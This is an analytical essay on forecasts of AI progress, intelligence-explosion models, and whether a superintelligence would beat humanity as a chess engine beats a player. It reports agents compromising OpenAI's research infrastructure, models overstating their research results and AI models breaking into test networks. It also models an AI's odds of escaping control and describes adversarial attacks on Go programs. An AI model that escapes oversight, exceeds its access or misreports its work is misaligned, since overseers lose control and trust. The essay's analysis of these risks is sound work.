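
Using the AI saves time only if c, the time spent instructing it and checking its work, is less than pT, where p is its success rate and T is the time the job would take without it. At the 15.8% success rate on freelance projects, a customer with a ten-hour job saves time only if instructing and checking take less than about an hour and a half. At a 90% success rate, the limit is nine hours. The person must also be able to spot the AI's mistakes, which was the problem in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment.

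The formula helps explain how AI could solve most of a benchmark's tasks and still slow down the developers in METR's study. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so AI would save them time only if prompting and checking took less than about 44% of the usual time. The formula underestimates the time AI saves when a person can repair a bad result instead of starting again, which is probably the usual case in offices.

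How easily people can check the work also explains which jobs are automated first. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Anyone at Epoch can see within seconds whether a chart is right, and the organization now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

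## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

AI companies have an unusual reason to automate AI research, because an AI that is better at this research could help build an even better one. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by this feedback loop.

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in 1993 under the name "singularity" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

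Good's argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If the difficulty rises fast enough, progress will slow even as the machines get smarter. Szabo went further, arguing that programs can't do much to improve themselves because they can't simulate how a new version will perform. Yudkowsky asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) how much improvement a given amount of thinking produces, a relationship that economists who study research had already modeled.

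### When each doubling comes faster

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. In the standard model,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The return to research effort is λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β.

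While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, that factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With β = 1.2, each takes 15% longer. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling took three months.

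| β (with λ = 1) | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 13% less time than the last | 17 months |
| 1.0 | the same time | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 15% more time than the last | 5 years |

In the first row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 23 months. Since that is impossible, something outside the model has to stop the growth before then.

Growth can be very fast even while it is slowing, although people often treat λ = β as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With λ = 1, progress becomes ten times as fast. If β is 1.2, progress then slows, but it returns to its old pace only after software has improved 100,000-fold, because 100,000^0.2 is 10.

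Nobody knows the two numbers well. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, put λ/β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. If λ is 1, the middle estimate is close to the first row of the table. With the same λ, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last when the ratio is 0.4, and 39% less time when it is 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

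The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is unlikely, partly because ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the steady doubling of transistors per chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have usually produced much smaller gains in what computers can do, and that any bottleneck can hold up the whole process. He adds that a claim this extraordinary needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

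In Thorstad's chip example, transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, then 2^(21β) = 18, so β is about 0.2, far below the threshold. If chips could do their own research and needed nothing else, each doubling would take 43% less time than the last. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but in his own example they don't get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion, and his point about bottlenecks is the more serious objection.

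### Running out of computing power

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips could not run a million times as many experiments, and the growth model above ignores this. Let K be computing power, L be research labor, and

research output = (0.5/K + 0.5/L)^(−1).

With K and L both at 1, output is 1. If K stays at 1, ten times the labor raises output to 1.82, and unlimited labor raises it only to 2.

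This omission can reverse the forecast. Near the ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling then takes 74% longer than the last instead of 13% less time.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labor and computing power. The ceiling depends strongly on that number, as the next table shows with the weights still equal.

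| Elasticity | Most that unlimited labor can multiply research output |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic method gave about 2.6, which means that labor can easily replace computing power. The estimate fell to about zero, which means that labor can barely replace it, after they accounted for experiments near the size of the best current models needing more computing power as those models grow. The two estimates support opposite answers to the title's question, and four companies are too few to settle it.

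Davidson, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), doubts that the limit would take effect soon. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them, and good researchers can choose more informative experiments or learn from small ones. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more pessimistic, arguing in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025) that research needs experiments as well as thinking and that a shortage of computing power could hold it back. The companies have better data than any of these writers but haven't published an estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says only that computing power is "another gating factor" and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

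### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. It is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional company automates all its programming in early 2027, uses the resulting agents to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. The team later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and its median dates were somewhat later.

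The team estimated when the first step would happen by extending a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, the nonprofit that had timed programmers with and without AI. A time horizon is how long a task takes a human when AI can complete it half the time. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

In *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal criticized the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether AI can do one-second tasks or one-hour tasks today. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the data.

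The team corrected some errors and later accepted much of this criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which finite horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of programming, and disagreements about the curve's shape lead to very different dates.

By August 2026 the team preferred a simpler method. Its target was the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI already made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

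log₂(19) × 5 = 21 months,

and gives May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, which is roughly the higher of the two results in METR's second experiment, the same sum gives May 2029.

The five-month doubling time relies on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their speed-up had risen from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. That alone would imply a doubling time of about two months. The team raised this to about three and a half because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo then settled on five, partly because other researchers, including Lifland, thought the gain was growing more slowly. The team accepts that staff probably overestimate the help they get, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, but argues that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had been growing. METR (2026) reviewed one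 of Anthropic's risk reports in May and thought a staff survey in it was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The forecasts varied widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

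Modelers answer critics like Thorstad and titotal by pointing out that the alternative to a model is usually a hunch, which also leaves things out, but nobody can see which ones. The team's own revisions are good evidence for this, because they corrected an omission that nobody could have found in a hunch. In August the team noticed that its model applied each software improvement immediately, although a company first has to train a new model with it. Adding the training time made very fast explosions less likely.

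The reply is limited, however, because models built by the same few people are likely to share omissions, which makes agreement among them much weaker evidence than it looks. In August, three different methods gave similar dates, and the team took that as a somewhat encouraging sign. Three months later, new evidence emerged that none of the methods had predicted.

### The November 2026 update

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and guessed that AI assistance explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

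Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. This estimate also put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. That was unexpected, because Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found progress on the scenario's other measures running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

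Under the bottleneck formula, 1.7 is a large number. With computing power fixed at 1, output of 1.7 requires 5.7 times the labor, and unlimited labor could add only another 18%. If METR is right, either computing power is easier to replace than the formula assumes or most of the possible speed-up has already happened. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

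The team now forecasts when AI will reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It tried several forecasting methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
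| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

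The last method deserves the least trust. Even among the most aggressive runs, fewer than one in 25 matched METR's estimate, so the forecast comes from the few unusual runs that did. A model that gave the present such a low probability is a poor guide to the following year unless its builders know what went wrong. Lifland and colleagues list possible explanations but say they couldn't reach strong conclusions.

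METR's estimate is uncertain too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

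The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. These models learn by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, its models began to improve about twice as fast, and nobody credited AI agents because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025.

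Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, progress sped up once and won't keep accelerating. But the first row of the table assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027, so the objection weakens the case for an explosion more than the case for an early date.

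Other forecasters expect much slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that this happens this century.

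Definitions explain little of the gap, since the AI Futures Project's milestone requires AI to beat top experts, while the institute's requires it only to beat the 90th percentile. The panel answered about six months before METR published its findings, and it didn't have to assume that nobody would slow AI down. Its members may also give more weight to what has delayed past technologies. But superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress before. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two models did.

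### How much AI research AI can do

The growth model starts from the point where AI does all the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is the best public evidence of how far away that is. The company's researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during those months, so researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

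Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI had pointed out in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

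Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Claude supplied some of the ratings itself. If that 26% took people no time and the rest went no faster, the company would get 35% more done. For progress to speed up 1.7-fold, AI would also have to help a great deal with the remaining 74%.

OpenAI's researchers still valued the agents highly. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. The researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment. Those interviewed said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

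Two experiments tested whether AI can do research without human guidance. In *Can AI Automate AI R&D Yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are little evidence of whether AI could invent one like it.

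In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

These experiments fit OpenAI's account quite well, since in all of them AI was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try or judging what it had found. This is evidence against forecasts of full automation within months. But two questions and one training method are a tiny sample, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by the time Epoch published.

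### A sudden drop in loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which offers a different kind of evidence. It gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining is the stage of learning from text before training with rewards, and the loss measures how badly each model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase.

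Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in six months than it did in the previous three years.

The starting point makes this look more dramatic than it is. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Anthropic's chief science officer made the same general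 point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that loss doesn't depend on training with rewards at all. The slow line therefore shows slow pretraining at one company during years when AI was improving quickly.

The break may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power began to produce gains at the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the fast line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up, whereas if AI is doing the research, the line should continue or get steeper. Another year of data could probably distinguish the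 two explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI made its measurements, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

The loss data and METR's assessment each show that progress at one company sped up, but they can't show directly that AI caused it. They are consistent with an early intelligence explosion, but also with a large one-off gain at each company. Software companies' output of code had grown far more than their output of finished programs, which is a reason not to assume that more research activity means equally more progress.

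### Bringing in the other players

All of the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. This assumption is reasonable for estimating what the technology allows, but anyone who reads the dates as plain predictions ignores the governments and companies that might slow it down. The team has stated the assumption clearly, and it published the November update quickly in part to argue for a slowdown. Readers who take the forecast seriously enough may act to prevent it from coming true.

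A slowdown can also be much smaller than it looks. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reward-based training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on models in its Astra class for security reasons, and the computing power they received fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Forecasters who model a pause also have to model how people will use the computing power it frees.

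Equations are bad at modeling this kind of reaction, so some researchers use role-playing games. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew partly on war games when they wrote *AI 2027*. Researchers including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players choose what to research and whom to trust, then have to deal with how the others respond. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described lessons from 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players often ended up racing each other, and good outcomes usually depended on rivals cooperating, which they found hard.

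Players in these games can do things that no modeler thought to list, such as leaking a rival's plans or nationalizing a company. But the designers still decide which technologies exist and how hard they are to reach, so the games can't test whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The paper also relies on the memories of the people who ran the games. Most players weren't heads of government or of AI companies, and they knew they would be safe whatever happened in the game, which real leaders in a race for superintelligence couldn't count on.

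## The argument that a superintelligence would beat humanity as a chess engine beats a player

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky and others who think such an AI could destroy humanity often compare fighting it to playing chess against an engine, a program that plays chess. The best engines beat every human player, and anyone can predict that result without predicting the moves.

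Critics object that chess is far too simple to stand for the world. It does leave out a great deal, but some of that would help people and some would help the AI, so the simplicity of chess doesn't show whether the comparison overstates or understates the AI's advantage.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary player. He couldn't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could do that would play at least as well as Kasparov, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city whose friend is driving him to the airport doesn't know which turns they will take, but he knows where they will end up.

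Chess ratings make such predictions precise. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 70 points gives 60%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 900 gives 99.4%.

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is about a man who won't accept that such gaps exist. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2400. A young woman named Tessa tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance. He loses, attributes the loss mostly to luck, and offers to team up with the master so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

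Humman is just as sure that nothing can be smarter than a human. Tessa replies that his reasoning would also prove that people are no smarter than squirrels. She points out that a human brain has to be small enough to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, while a machine could be the size of a building, think thousands of times faster and share memories among its copies. She adds that such a machine wouldn't have to win every contest to take over the world.

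That is a good answer to anyone who thinks human intelligence is the highest possible. Some readers complained that Humman was a caricature, but the master himself points out a more important problem when he tells Humman that one player can be simply better than another in "the smaller universe of chess", and that the possibilities of chess are not as wide as the Earth. Outside chess, he says, Humman surely knows many things that the master doesn't.

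### What chess leaves out

In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2021), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing". One reason is that chess and Go players can see the whole board. The table lists this and other features that are fixed in chess.

| In chess | In a conflict with an AI | Whom the difference could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both players see every piece | Each side can hide its plans | Either side |
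| There are two players | There are many governments, companies and AIs, which can form alliances | Either side |
| Both start with equal forces | People start with the armies, factories and power stations | People |
| The rules give both players the same goal | The AI may not want anything that requires a fight | People |
| Practice games are free | A failed attempt can alert the other side | Mostly people |
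| The rules list every legal move | Either side can find moves that nobody listed | Probably the more capable side |

A weaker chess player can easily win if the stronger one starts with fewer pieces. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* gives a rough calculation for AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. It puts the program's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Taking away AlphaZero's queen would then lower its effective rating to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to score 99.7% against it, compared with 0.3% when both sides start with equal forces.

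This estimate probably understates what an engine can do with fewer pieces. The developers of another engine, Leela, later trained a version to play without its queen, and it has beaten many strong players in fast games. But even the best engine can't win with only a king.

Humanity's advantage in resources may not last, because people are handing some of them over to AI. Companies give AI agents access to their computers largely to save time, whereas a chess player would not give the opponent a rook for that reason. At Anthropic, agents already work more hours than people do. Anyone whose argument relies on people controlling the factories and computers needs to show that people will still control them when the AI becomes dangerous.

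Free practice matters too. AlphaGo Zero played itself 4.9 million times before it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Losing a practice game cost it nothing. Suppose that an AI tries to escape human control and each attempt works with probability s. If an attempt fails, people notice and shut the AI down for good with probability d. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

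s/(s + (1 − s)d).

If s is 1% and nobody ever notices a failure, the AI is certain to succeed eventually. If people notice one failure in ten, its chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9%, and if they notice half, to about 2%. The formula assumes that people can shut down every copy and that the AI doesn't get better between attempts, so the true risk could be much higher. Still, noticing failures can reduce the risk more than making each attempt harder.

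The analogy also assumes that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with people's goals, which needs a separate argument. A chess engine tries to checkmate its opponent because its programmers built it to win. The engine's strength does not show that a superintelligence would want to harm people, or would want anything that people could prevent it from getting.

### Does long-term planning pay?

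The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many kinds of work, including software engineering and hacking. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they argue that intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy. They count designing a bridge or writing software as a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its own merits. Setting a company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal, since nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

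Their main reason is that the world is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every d days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. It is then useful for

d × log₂(E/e)

days. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model fits this pattern, because its forecasts are valuable a few days ahead but don't let anyone plan around next year's storms.

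Barak and Edelman find a similar pattern in Swedish army test scores. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%.

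The same data also contain evidence against them, because executives of larger companies had higher scores. Executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those of companies with 25 to 249 about 0.6. Averages for whole occupations also reflect who gets the job and don't measure how much better an exceptionally intelligent person would do it. The gap between doctors and executives is also tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

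The argument from chaos is better, but it applies only to plans that require long forecasts. A driver who can't predict the traffic can still reach the airport by changing route along the way. An AI could likewise adjust its plans every hour while collecting money, computers and allies, which would be useful in most futures. People can adjust too, but a faster and better-informed opponent would usually do it better. Chaos therefore rules out schemes that depend on predicting a long chain of countermoves, but it doesn't rule out every way of gaining power over many years.

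A commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one winning strategy. Showing that some strategies would fail doesn't show that all of them would, just as ruling out some routes to a technology doesn't rule out the rest. But inventors can usually try again after a failure, and an AI may not be able to.

Barak and Edelman also say that the AI's opponents would be people with powerful AI of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. This corrects the chess comparison, in which a person plays alone.

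In chess, teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero. They presume that the human players would now be superfluous. In Yudkowsky's story, Tessa similarly argues that Humman couldn't help the master, because describing a position to him and checking his answer would take longer than finding the move without him. In a company or a government, people can contribute more than advice because they own the property and have the legal authority, but those advantages help only as long as the law can be enforced against the AI.

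Their essay predates much of the recent progress in training AI by trial and reward. They said the method had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and they gave a good reason. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 tries. Companies have since used the method successfully in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's agents can also complete some research tasks that would take a person several hours, but a ten-year strategy takes much longer to check.

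### Is intelligence the same as power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the comparison on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that technology has greatly increased humanity's power. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable AI systems depend on human and institutional choices for power in the real world.

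Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can outperform people by as much in other fields as it does in chess. Narayanan argued in slides published by the World Bank that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor think that chance limits what anyone can achieve in many fields and that people are already close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

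*The Power of Intelligence* distinguishes two reasons why a superintelligence might barely outperform people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence can't do it well, like making some predictions about a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are of the second kind.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replies that some limit must exist but there is no reason to expect it at the human level. Forecasting has improved within living memory, from political pundits to carefully selected superforecasters and then to teams using statistical tools. An observer at any of these stages could have mistaken the best performance so far for the best possible. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how much improvement is left, and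 the paper accepts that in forecasting there may not be very much.

Some evidence already goes against the prediction about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either another person, who could earn a bonus, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude succeeded more often, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. But the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and changing someone's quiz answer is far easier than getting a guard to open a door.

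The distinction between intelligence and power is correct, but it is less reassuring for an AI that can send messages, spend money and write software than for an isolated one. Such an AI can use its intelligence to gain power. Kapoor is right that people decide whether to give an AI this access. However, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AIs get it. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised prediction software, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospital.

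Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Yudkowsky about the premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that they exclude superintelligent AI from their argument about how people and AI will divide work, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they are wrong, their account of ordinary AI doesn't show that people could control a superintelligence.

### Moves that nobody listed

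Defenders of the chess comparison have a stronger argument if they concede that the world doesn't resemble chess and argue that this makes the danger worse. In chess, the weaker player at least knows every move the stronger one could make.

In *Strong Cognitive Uncontainability*, an article for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines someone from the 10th century guessing how people in the 20th century cool their houses. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even a drawing of one wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't know that a gas cools when it expands. People facing a superintelligence might be just as ignorant of some of its options.

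Tic-tac-toe shows how much the rules can protect the weaker side. Anyone who knows the right moves can always get a draw, even against a superintelligence. But if two people play in a room for a prize, one could bribe the other, distract them or cheat while they are looking away. These options would give a more cunning player a large advantage.

Plans for containing AI can also depend on a fixed list of moves. Narayanan and Kapoor favor methods like auditing and monitoring, and compare them to the filters that protect people from fraudulent email. The AI Futures Project replies that ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which of their own tools they can trust, that no attacker will spend a government's resources on attacking them, and that the police and courts will keep working. Against a superintelligence, the monitoring software might itself work against the defenders.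 A plan that works under these assumptions solves a small game, and it could fail if one of them is false.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has produced the most relevant evidence so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which it published on December 1, 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get through, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

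The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. No active defenders were there to notice the intrusion and disconnect machines, so the models, unlike a chess engine, had no opponent responding to their moves. The result is strong evidence that AI can find ways into a network that its builders hadn't planned, but not that it could do so against a security team with its own AI tools.

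Tests can also have unlisted moves. In July 2026, a model's actions in one of the institute's simulated tests reached a real software project.

An open world gives people more options too. They can cut off electricity, isolate a network, change a law or build another AI to monitor the first. A superintelligence would probably find more of the useful moves, but people may need only one that works.

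### Simple tricks that beat superhuman programs

In Go, a weaker program has beaten a much stronger one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Amateurs could easily beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

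People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without computer help during play. Based on Elo ratings, he would have had almost no chance. Ratings work well when players meet the usual range of opponents, but none of those opponents had been looking for this weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had trained it on examples of the trick, but a new attacker beat that version 91% of the time. The researchers next trained an attacker and a defender against each other over several rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of games. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and an attacker won 78% of games against it. Some defenses stopped known attacks, but none stopped new ones, most of which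 were variations on the original trick.

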